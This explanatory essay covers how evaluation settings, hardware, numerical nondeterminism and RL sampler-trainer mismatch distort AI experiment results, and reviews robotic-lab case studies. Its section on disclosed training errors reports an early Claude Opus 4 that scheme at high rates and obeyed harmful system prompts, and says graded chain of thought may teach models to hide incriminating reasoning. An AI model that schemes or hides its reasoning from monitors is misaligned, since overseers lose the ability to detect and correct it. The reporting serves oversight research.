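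Identical settings can favour one model over another. A limit of 3,000 tokens has little effect on a model that answers briefly, but it cuts off one that reasons at length, and the script then marks the unfinished answer wrong. Similarly, models trained to follow instructions lose accuracy if the script leaves out the formatting they learned from, while some models without that training do better without the formatting. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings to each model, but the amount of tuning then becomes another difference between models. The specification should state whether the team wants identical or tuned settings, because an executor could reasonably choose either.

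### Two meanings of a memory limit

Coding benchmarks for AI agents depend more on the machine they run on. The agent installs software, runs programs and tries again, so the memory available to it can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, one such benchmark, on its own machines, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

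Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task that amount and stopped the task as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system let tasks exceed the amount temporarily. Both systems followed the recommendation, but a brief spike in memory use could end a task on Anthropic's system that would have kept running on the leaderboard's.

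To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8 per cent of tasks under the strictest limit, 2.1 per cent with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5 per cent with no cap. The success rate barely changed between the strictest limit and three times the recommended resources, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then reduced infrastructure errors by only 1.6 points more, but raised the success rate by almost four. Overall, the success rate was six points higher with no cap than under the strictest limit.

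Extra memory thus prevented accidental crashes up to a point, and beyond that it made the test easier. One task, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science software, and under a tight memory limit the task runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A generous limit permits both approaches, so a comparison between two models can depend on the memory limit, which few people report.

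Anthropic recommends that a specification state both the amount of memory a task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system stops it. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the set-ups match. The effect of extra memory varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Rerunning an agent on the same set-up also changes its score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, draws on 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was used.

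Sometimes part of a test does not run. OpenAI's evaluations of its o3 and o4-mini models covered only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI, a research group. If a model solves 70 per cent of the 477, its score on the full set could be anything from 67 to 71 per cent, depending on how it does on the other 23. Whatever made those 23 problems hard to run may also make them harder to solve than the rest.

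Other faults are in the tasks, so they recur in every run, even when the script does exactly what was specified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so identical requests should get identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New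 York City".

The differences between answers start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,230 one at a time, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 each time and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a much smaller discrepancy can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on that choice, so the answers then diverge.

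The order of the additions varies mainly because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together and divides up its additions differently for large and small batches. The answers a researcher gets therefore depend on how busy the server is, which no experiment specification records. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines shows that this is not the main reason, since repeating the same calculation on the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result.

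The company rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Whether exact repetition is worth the extra time depends on the purpose. It helps with finding bugs, because any difference between two runs must come from something the team changed. It does not make a score more accurate. If a model gets 9 of 30 questions right on every run, the repeats add no information beyond the first run, and a trivial change of wording might have given 7 or 11. An evaluation at temperature zero with no repeats does not show this variation.

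### When sampler and trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can do more than change an answer. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and another program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training is on-policy if the answers come from the same model that the update adjusts. In its simplest form, the update is

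θ ← θ + μ E[R(a) ∇ log π(a)], with a drawn from π,

where θ stands for the model's weights, μ is the step size, R(a) is the reward for answer a, and π(a) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The term ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer more likely.

Generating answers takes most of the time, so laboratories use fast software for that step, such as vLLM, and different software for the update. As Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out, the update then becomes

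θ ← θ + μ E[R(a) ∇ log π_train(a)], with a drawn from π_infer.

The sampler and the trainer load the same weights but round and add numbers differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. Yao and colleagues found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. The configuration file may still list the run as on-policy, but the run is off-policy because the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

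The size of the disagreement for one token is the ratio

k = p / q = π_train(token | preceding text) / π_infer(token | preceding text),

which is 1 when the programs agree.

A mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities can bias training. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good answers that both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each update changes the first answer's log-odds by 0.5 times the step size, upward when the first answer is sampled and downward when the second is. With on-policy samples, these changes cancel on average. With the sampler's answers, the average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 times the step size, so the model learns to prefer the first answer solely because of the software mismatch. Many methods subtract the average reward first, which would remove the drift here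 because both rewards are equal, but would not correct every such distortion.

Multiplying each update by k, which is called importance weighting, fixes the example. The first answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and the second gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the average change becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.

Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems three times. In the first run, which didn't correct for disagreement between the sampler and the trainer, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the disagreement spiked sharply around step 318. In the second, which used importance weighting, training went smoothly and the disagreement stayed small. In the third, the company used its batch-independent calculations to make the sampler and trainer agree to the last bit, and training again went smoothly. One run of each kind isn't enough to tell how often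 such collapses happen, but the third run is good evidence that the disagreement contributed to this one.

The average difference between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities can hide a large disagreement on a single token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens in an answer, or even one, often triggered a collapse. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the rest of the answer differed by about 0.001 on average. The sampler would then produce that token about forty times as often as the trainer.

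Engineers have proposed several remedies, and they do not agree on the cause:

- Truncated importance sampling, which *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025) presents, uses the weight min(k, C), where C is a cap. Without a cap, a token with probability 0.1 in the trainer and 0.001 in the sampler would count a hundred times over.
- The LongCat-Next team filters out cases where the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Its earlier attempts had delayed the collapse by only a few steps.
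- *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is not a fixed numerical flaw, and that it grows with the noise in the updates as training goes on. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which it treats as an early warning.
- *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a sampler built to match its trainer exactly, so that researchers can separate the mismatch from the many other faults that can make a run collapse.

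The explanations may be compatible, since small rounding differences could start the problem and large updates could amplify it. The remedies (the cap, the threshold and the learning-rate rule) all change what the model learns.

Correcting one token at a time is also incomplete because, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes, k adjusts the probability of the next token but not of the text before it. If each ratio were off by 0.1 per cent in a random direction, the errors would typically compound to about 6 per cent over an answer of 4,096 tokens. If they were all off in the same direction, the sampler's probability for the whole answer would be wrong by a factor of about 60.

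An executor can at least measure the problem. The training toolkit Swift can record the mismatch without changing the training. One of its measures, the effective sample size, is the share of the samples that still count after weighting. It equals 1 when the programs agree and would be 0.96 in the two-answer example. The documentation of verl, a widely used library for this kind of training, describes the sampler as a separate policy even when it has the same model weights as the trainer.

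The mismatch could easily spoil an experiment that a predictor had recommended. Suppose a team trains two models, each with a different reward rule, and the second rule happens to produce more of the rare tokens on which the programs disagree. If only the second run collapses, the team would probably read the log and wrongly blame the reward rule.

### Training errors that companies have disclosed

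An error that lets training finish normally is harder to notice than a collapsed run. Anthropic disclosed one in May 2025 in the system card (a developer's safety report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4. The company had intended to include a fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts, the top-level instructions that a developer gives a model, but the run left it out. No other fine-tuning dataset contained such prompts.

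Anthropic found the omission while investigating why early versions of the model obeyed almost any instruction in a system prompt. In simulated tests, a version told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets placed orders for fentanyl and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. After the company restored the dataset and made several other changes, the model rarely behaved this way. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause.

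The omission also complicated an outside evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined an early version affected by the missing file, found that it schemed at high rates and advised against releasing it. Anthropic believes that the model's excessive obedience accounts for most of these findings, though not all, and exactly how much the missing file contributed is unknown. Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model. It concluded from its own similar scenarios that the behaviour was now in line with other models.

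A later error let the program that awards reward in training read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the reward program can also read it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic therefore meant to keep the reasoning from the program, but in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models, but considers it plausible that it affected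 their ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

OpenAI disclosed a similar error in May 2026. It had a policy against grading the chain of thought, but a new automated system found that the company had done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's tests showed no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, though the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* finds this evidence largely reassuring.

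Simple checks could have caught the larger of these errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 examples include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000, though the reader would have to know what to look for. Redwood Research also describes another, earlier error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes. A reader would need at least 30,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that rare. A better test for such cases is to have a script change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the reward changes, repeating this for as many episodes as needed.

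### What a runnable specification has to fix

These failures suggest what a specification needs before a script can run it. The middle column applies each item to the medical fine-tuning experiment.

| What to fix | In the medical experiment | The failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule, full prompts and code version | The judge's exact instructions and a rule for unreadable answers | LLaMA-65B lost 15 points on MMLU |
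| Sampling settings and answer length | Temperature, top-p and a limit long enough for complete reasoning | Temperature alone moved mathematics scores by up to 15 points |
| Number of runs | Ten training seeds per copy, with the mean and spread | The Open-RS gains vanished over ten seeds |
| Hardware, software and batching | One type of processor, one packaged set of software, and whether outputs must repeat exactly | One prompt gave 80 answers at temperature zero |
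| Resource limits | Guaranteed memory, the point at which the system stops a job, and a time limit | Terminal-Bench scores differed by six points |
| Required test cases | All 180 cases, and what to do if one crashes | OpenAI's evaluations left out 23 problems |
| Sampler and trainer | If the team uses reinforcement learning: both programs, the correction, and the mismatch at which to stop | Reward collapsed in an uncorrected run |
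| Data loaded | The number of examples and a digital fingerprint for each file, which the script checks at the start | Claude Opus 4's training left out a dataset |
| What each program may read | The judge sees the reasoning and the answer, but not which copy wrote them | Reward code saw the reasoning in 8 per cent of episodes |

The fingerprint in the eighth row proves only that the script loaded the named file, so someone still has to open the file and check its contents. Using ten training seeds per copy would require ten times as many training runs, so a team might reasonably use three and accept that it could detect only a large effect.

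A list like this covers only failures that somebody has already seen. Hugging Face's users and Anthropic's engineers each discovered a problem because their scores did not match a figure from elsewhere, but a new experiment has no such figure. The specification could supply one by requiring the script to first test a model whose score other people have already measured. If that model were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, tested on AIME'24 with ten seeds behind each of the two scores, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. The test would expose a scoring rule that lowered the score by 15 points, but would probably miss one that lowered it by two.

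A normal score on the reference run would not have revealed that the reward code could read the models' reasoning. It also would not reveal that two training files had been swapped, because the reference run does not use them. The script needs a specific test for each of these faults, such as altering the reasoning to see whether the reward changes, or printing ten examples from each file for a person to read before training starts.

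## Two robotic laboratories: checking the plan and reading the result

Robotic laboratories have the same problems as training scripts, and they also handle liquids, powders and furnaces that don't always behave as the instructions assume. In a study published in February 2026, the language model GPT-5 designed protein-making reactions. Software checked each design, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried it out. At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, robots made powders that calculations had predicted to be stable. The robots drew little criticism, but other chemists strongly disputed how the laboratory's software had interpreted the measurements.

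Neither laboratory used the kind of predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. Ginkgo used GPT-5 instead, and the A-Lab used a mixture of databases, calculations and smaller machine-learning models, so both cases are evidence only about execution and analysis.

### One design, from file to measurement

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of molecules taken from broken-open cells, rather than in living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients, and their effects depend on each other. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, asked GPT-5 for recipes that would make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows, so a machine can measure how much a reaction has made.

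Each design filled a plastic plate with 384 small wells. GPT-5 produced a structured file with 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells, and a program checked the file against a schema. A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields a valid specification must contain and the values each field may take. Ginkgo's schema had three parts. The first covered the plate, including its layout and the number and position of the controls. The second covered the sample and its number of repeats. The third covered the ingredients, which had to be in stock and within permitted volumes.

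Much of the checking is simple arithmetic. A reaction has a volume of 20 microlitres, of which the standard procedure uses 2 for a base solution, 2 for DNA and 5 for cell extract. That leaves 11 for everything else. If a recipe needs 12 microlitres of other ingredients, a program can reject it before the robots run it. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed the check. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls such failures "paper experiments", meaning designs that look plausible in writing but that the robots cannot carry out.

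Another program then translated the approved file into instructions for the laboratory's instruments. Ginkgo's staff had written the procedures behind these instructions and deliberately did not let GPT-5 write them. GPT-5 could change what went into the wells but not the sequence of robot actions. The robots dispensed the liquids, and an instrument took a quick reading to confirm that the cell extract had gone in. The plate then went into an incubator, normally for 20 hours at 30 °C. Afterwards, a plate reader measured the brightness of each well, and software converted it into grams of protein per litre by comparing it with 15 known concentrations on the same plate.

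Two plates with identical design files could be incubated differently. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Others had six hours with shaking, depending on which instrument was free. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 received only the protein yields. From the fourth round on, it also received the actual incubation times, the batch numbers of the ingredients and a record of liquid-handling errors, so it could take these variations into account.

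The results went back to GPT-5, which used them to design the next round. This feedback matters a great deal for whether the whole system counts as an agent.

### Six rounds and a cheaper protein

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new ingredients it had suggested |
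| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding those ingredients to the stock list |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more data and a paper on the best earlier recipe |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept largely the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The six rounds used 480 plates. Over the whole study, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates in six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe, which cost $698. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27 per cent more than the published recipe's 2.39.

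These figures come from small tubes that people filled by hand. The robots had searched for good recipes in plates, where reactions get less oxygen and usually make much less protein. In the 384-well plates, the winning recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, only slightly more than the roughly 0.25 that Smith and colleagues estimate for the earlier recipe. Of the six top recipes they list, the one that cost least in tubes had the lowest yield in those plates.

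GPT-5's share of the improvement is also uncertain. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the earlier recipe's cost. That recipe used 30 per cent extract and about 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre, while all six top recipes use 25 per cent and 5 nanomoles per litre, the standard amounts in Ginkgo's procedure. Some of the saving may therefore come from settings that people chose. The earlier recipe's price and yield are another laboratory's published figures, and Smith and colleagues report no parallel search by a conventional optimisation method using the same robots and ingredients. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but many things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

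People also prepared the solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, monitored them remotely and tested troublesome liquids by hand. OpenAI notes that the study covers only one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test.

In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs before anyone ran them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high scores, and others came from designs with low scores. Si and colleagues had found much the same with human reviewers of research plans.

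### What the schema let through

Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one design, GPT-5 had tried to override the fixed 2 microlitres of base solution to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the total volume above the limit. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other design, GPT-5 had converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every recipe well on that plate received only glucose and ribose as added ingredients, and none made any protein.

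An error rate below 1 per cent is impressive, but it covers only the flaws that people noticed after the run. They would easily notice a plate that made no protein, but they could miss one that was designed to answer a useless question or that compared two recipes unfairly, because its numbers would look ordinary.

The next table separates the faults that a schema can detect from those it can't, using the protein reactions and the medical fine-tuning experiment as examples.

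| | Protein reactions | Medical fine-tuning | Can a schema check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Each volume is a number | The learning rate is a number | Yes |
| Range | The dispenser can deliver each volume | The learning rate lies between set limits | Yes |
| Total | The volumes add up to 20 microlitres | The test list has all 180 cases | Yes |
| Controls | The plate includes its standards and blanks | The two training files have different fingerprints | Yes |
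| Contents | The bottle holds what its label says | The "correct" medical answers are correct | No |
| Comparison | Recipes with and without an ingredient are otherwise alike | The two sets of answers differ only in accuracy | Only for differences somebody has listed |
| Measure | Yield in plates predicts yield in tubes | The judge's score reflects deception | No |

The fingerprint rule would catch one training file used twice, but not two files that had been swapped.

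Early in Ginkgo's first round, the spread among repeats of the same recipe exceeded 40 per cent of the average yield. Some of the solutions in its bottles were too concentrated for the dispenser to measure accurately, and others had formed solid particles. The design files were valid, so the schema could not detect these faults. But it required four repeats of every recipe, and the differences among them revealed the problem. After the staff diluted or replaced the solutions, the typical spread fell to 17 per cent.

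A comparison can be unfair even when the reagents and robots are in order. In the last round, recipes containing an inexpensive additive called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for recipes without it. GPT-5 offered a biochemical explanation, but it had also chosen which recipes would contain spermidine and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues call this and GPT-5's similar conclusions plausible but in need of further experiments. The schema could have required each recipe with spermidine to be paired with an otherwise identical recipe without it, but only if somebody had decided beforehand to test spermidine's effect.

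### Adding rules about the science

Besides formats and volumes, a schema can include an expert's criteria for what makes a particular kind of experiment valid. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves liquids. In one example, a test for a particular piece of DNA includes a blank that should contain none, so a signal from the blank reveals contamination. A program that makes the robot use the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then the blank will contaminate the blank and ruin the test, even though the program is valid Python, passes the manufacturer's simulator and runs without an error.

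Setty and colleagues wrote 22 rules of this kind and gave them to a language model along with the robot's program. They tested the system on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a deliberate mistake. The system scored 0.97 on a measure that combines missed mistakes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and did better than either the rules or the language model alone. It also flagged two programs from the manufacturer's tutorials that Setty and colleagues had labelled correct, and both programs did reuse a tip wrongly. But each deliberate mistake broke one of the 22 rules, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system catches mistakes that no rule describes.

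A correct program can still fail physically, so Setty and colleagues also pointed a camera at the robot. In a small demonstration, the system detected a missing pipette tip in all five trials. With its default settings, it detected that the robot had dispensed too little coloured dye in three of five trials for each of two colours, but it detected no shortfall in any of the five trials with water.

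*RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) applies the same separation to experiments with drones and walking robots. The researcher declares each factor (a condition that the experiment controls, such as flying height) and the values it may take. Software checks the set-up before each trial and the recording afterwards, and only trials that pass both checks count as evidence. The second check exists because a flight script finished normally and reported success when no flight had taken place. In one laboratory experiment, counting every trial would have raised the average error in the drone's estimated position from 71 to 76 millimetres.

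Lorite-Mora states exactly what such checks guarantee. For a trial t, let δ_f(t) be the declared value of factor f and ρ_f(t) the value that actually held. Let F_G be the set of factors with a sound check, meaning one that passes only when the two values agree. Then

t counts as evidence ⇒ ρ_f(t) = δ_f(t) for every f in F_G.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it helps locate unnoticed errors, which can remain in a factor that has no check or an unsound one. Lorite-Mora tested this by introducing faults into simulated flights. One check counted the running programs but did not identify which simulated world they belonged to. When a complete set of programs was left over from another world, the check passed every time and the drone flew in the wrong world. Such flights raised the measured tracking error for one condition by 28 per cent. With two further checks, the system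 blocked all 15 attempts with faults that had previously got past it, though Lorite-Mora wrote those checks knowing what the faults were.

Declared formats may also suit an AI that has to write specifications. Lorite-Mora gave two Claude models the same requests for experiments and had them answer either with declarations or with ordinary scripts. For feasible requests, the declarations matched the requested design in 32 of 32 cases and the scripts in 27 of 32. Four of the five mismatches came from a single request, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. One script would have flown a drone at 4 metres instead of 1 without reporting anything unusual. A declaration would have had to list 4 metres among the permitted values, where a person or program could detect it.

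### Forty-one materials in seventeen days

The A-Lab published its results in November 2023 in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempted, a success rate of 71 per cent, after 17 days of continuous work. Its title and numbers have since changed.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) describes how the laboratory worked. The team picked target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and were missing from a large database of known crystals. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine.

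A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. A neural network compared each pattern with those of known compounds and the target to predict what the powder contained. A second program then ran Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the laboratory recorded a success. Otherwise, an algorithm proposed another recipe, and the robots tried again.

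### The objection: the powders were already known

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that some of the fitted patterns did not resemble the data. Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full re-analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 claimed materials, the original 41 and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of these:

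- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements so badly that it proved nothing.
- In 8 cases, the team had fitted a different crystal structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the orderly arrangement of atoms that would have made the compound new.
- In 3 cases, the compound was already in the database of known crystals.

The most common error was to list an ordered version of a known disordered material as a new compound. Many crystals are disordered, meaning that two kinds of metal atom share the same set of positions at random. The error arose because the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets could handle only ordered crystals, in which each kind of atom has its own positions.

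One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how an experiment can make the intended mixture and still not support the claim. The orderly version should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion to form a well-known disordered solid. The repeating unit of its crystal changes size steadily with the mixture, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For three parts magnesium to one part nickel, the expected size is

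0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203,

and the A-Lab's own value was 4.203. The powder therefore seems to have contained the right metals in the right ratio, in the arrangement that chemists already knew.

Leeman and colleagues trace the mistake to a habit of looking only for confirmation. The software checked whether the target compound could explain the pattern, but it also needed to check whether known compounds could explain it equally well. If they can, even an excellent fit is almost no evidence for the new compound. In an invented example, if the new compound would give a good fit 95 per cent of the time and a known lookalike would do so 90 per cent of the time, a good fit raises the probability of the new compound from 50 per cent to only 51.

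Better software would not always solve this, because tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically. An X-ray pattern may therefore not show whether the two are ordered. Leeman and colleagues think five of the A-Lab's compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists had described in the 1980s. Ruling out disorder in the hardest cases would take another kind of measurement.

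### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, answered Palgrave's first comments in December 2023, before the full critique appeared. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Ceder presented new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. This could show that the robots had made the right mixture, but not whether a compound was ordered or disordered, since both forms contain the same elements. Ceder also accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. The aim, as quoted in Chemistry World (2024), was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports the A-Lab team's reply on novelty, which was that "new" had meant missing from its databases, and that these were not exhaustive.

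The journal published a correction in January 2026. The corrected paper reports 36 successes among 57 targets, or 63 per cent. It lists four more compounds that the A-Lab had reported as made as inconclusive, because other known materials could explain their X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36, which came from the original list and included two compounds made with human help.

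The correction also narrows the claim. The title no longer contains the word "novel", and the targets are now "new to the lab", meaning absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe models. The paper acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of them. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Making a compound that chemists already knew can therefore count as a success, so the most common error on the critics' list no longer contradicts the success count. The two sides still disagree about the fits. Szymanski and colleagues write that in all 36 cases only a model that includes the target gives a satisfactory fit, while Leeman and colleagues had found many of the original fits meaningless.

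| Step | Leeman and colleagues | Szymanski and colleagues, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Calculations ignored disorder and listed known materials as new | Targets were new to the lab; errors in calculated stability may explain three failures |
| Making the powder | Impressive automation, but many samples were impure | Short heating and no regrinding left some targets unmade |
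| Reading the X-ray pattern | Automated refinement was unreliable and did not rule out known materials | Software usually identified the main component; four cases were inconclusive |
| Overall result | No new materials | 36 of 57 targets made |

Both sides attribute at least some of the false successes to misread X-ray patterns, and neither thinks the main problem was robots mixing the wrong powders. The critics also make a strong case about the choice of targets, because a compound that differs from a known one only in the ordering of its atoms is hard to confirm with X-rays alone. The specification for such a target should have included a measurement that could distinguish the two.

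In the public archive PubMed Central, the one-sentence summary on the corrected paper still gives the old numbers, 41 novel compounds and 58 targets. An AI trained on that page would be exposed to both versions of the result.

### Keeping the other explanations

Some of the same researchers have since built *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), an analysis tool that addresses the main complaint. Several combinations of compounds can often explain one X-ray pattern, so *Dara* lists every combination it finds that fits well, and an expert can then choose between them or order a different measurement. It starts with single compounds and adds others one at a time, up to five by default. It refines each promising combination against the measured pattern and stops adding compounds when another no longer improves the fit enough.

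That benefit is easy to lose in an automated laboratory. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes a system in which language models received Dara's results. The laboratory kept only the combination with the best fit for each sample, although the models also received a measure of how good that fit was. People later re-examined all the patterns by hand and found that the software had identified the main components correctly every time. It had sometimes explained a single peak with several compounds, and sometimes missed small impurities. This is a much better record than the A-Lab's, but the materials were different, so Dara may not account for all of the improvement.

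### Testing the analysis of a training experiment

In the medical fine-tuning experiment, the language model that judges the answers does the job of the A-Lab's X-ray software. A perfect training run cannot make up for a judge that misreads the answers. Let d be the true share of deceptive answers, m the share of deceptive answers that the judge misses, and f the share of honest answers that it wrongly calls deceptive. The measured rate is then

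d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f.

Suppose both copies of the model deceive in 20 per cent of cases, and the judge misses a fifth of the deceptive answers from each and also tends to mistake sincere errors for lies. The copy trained on wrong answers makes more sincere errors, so f is 0.25 for that copy and 0.10 for the other. The measured deception rates are then 36 and 24 per cent, and the team would report a 12-point rise in deception when there was none. Hu and colleagues measured a gap of about that size in the Llama model, though there is no evidence that their judge made this mistake.

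Checks on execution would not find this fault. Somebody has to test the judge separately, for example by hand-labelling a sample of each copy's answers without knowing which copy wrote them. With 100 honest answers from each copy, the difference between 0.25 and 0.10 would be almost three standard errors, so the team would probably notice it.

Another easy test is to give the analysis script two batches of answers from the same copy, labelled as if they came from different copies. A clear difference between the batches would suggest an error in the script. This test cannot replace the hand-labelled sample because it would not detect the biased judge, which treats both batches alike.

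Other people can repeat the analysis only if they have the raw results. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's X-ray data from published graphs, so their data was of lower quality than the originals. A training experiment can avoid this with almost no extra effort by saving every answer along with the judge's score. A new judge can then score the old answers without anyone retraining the models.

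The timing of the check matters when one experiment leads to the next. The A-Lab stopped looking for recipes once its software reported that a powder was more than half target material, so a false success ended the search for a recipe that worked. The manual re-examination came too late to change what the robots did. A team that fine-tunes models in several rounds should test its judge before using the first round's scores to choose the second round's datasets.

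## An automated executor for AI research ideas

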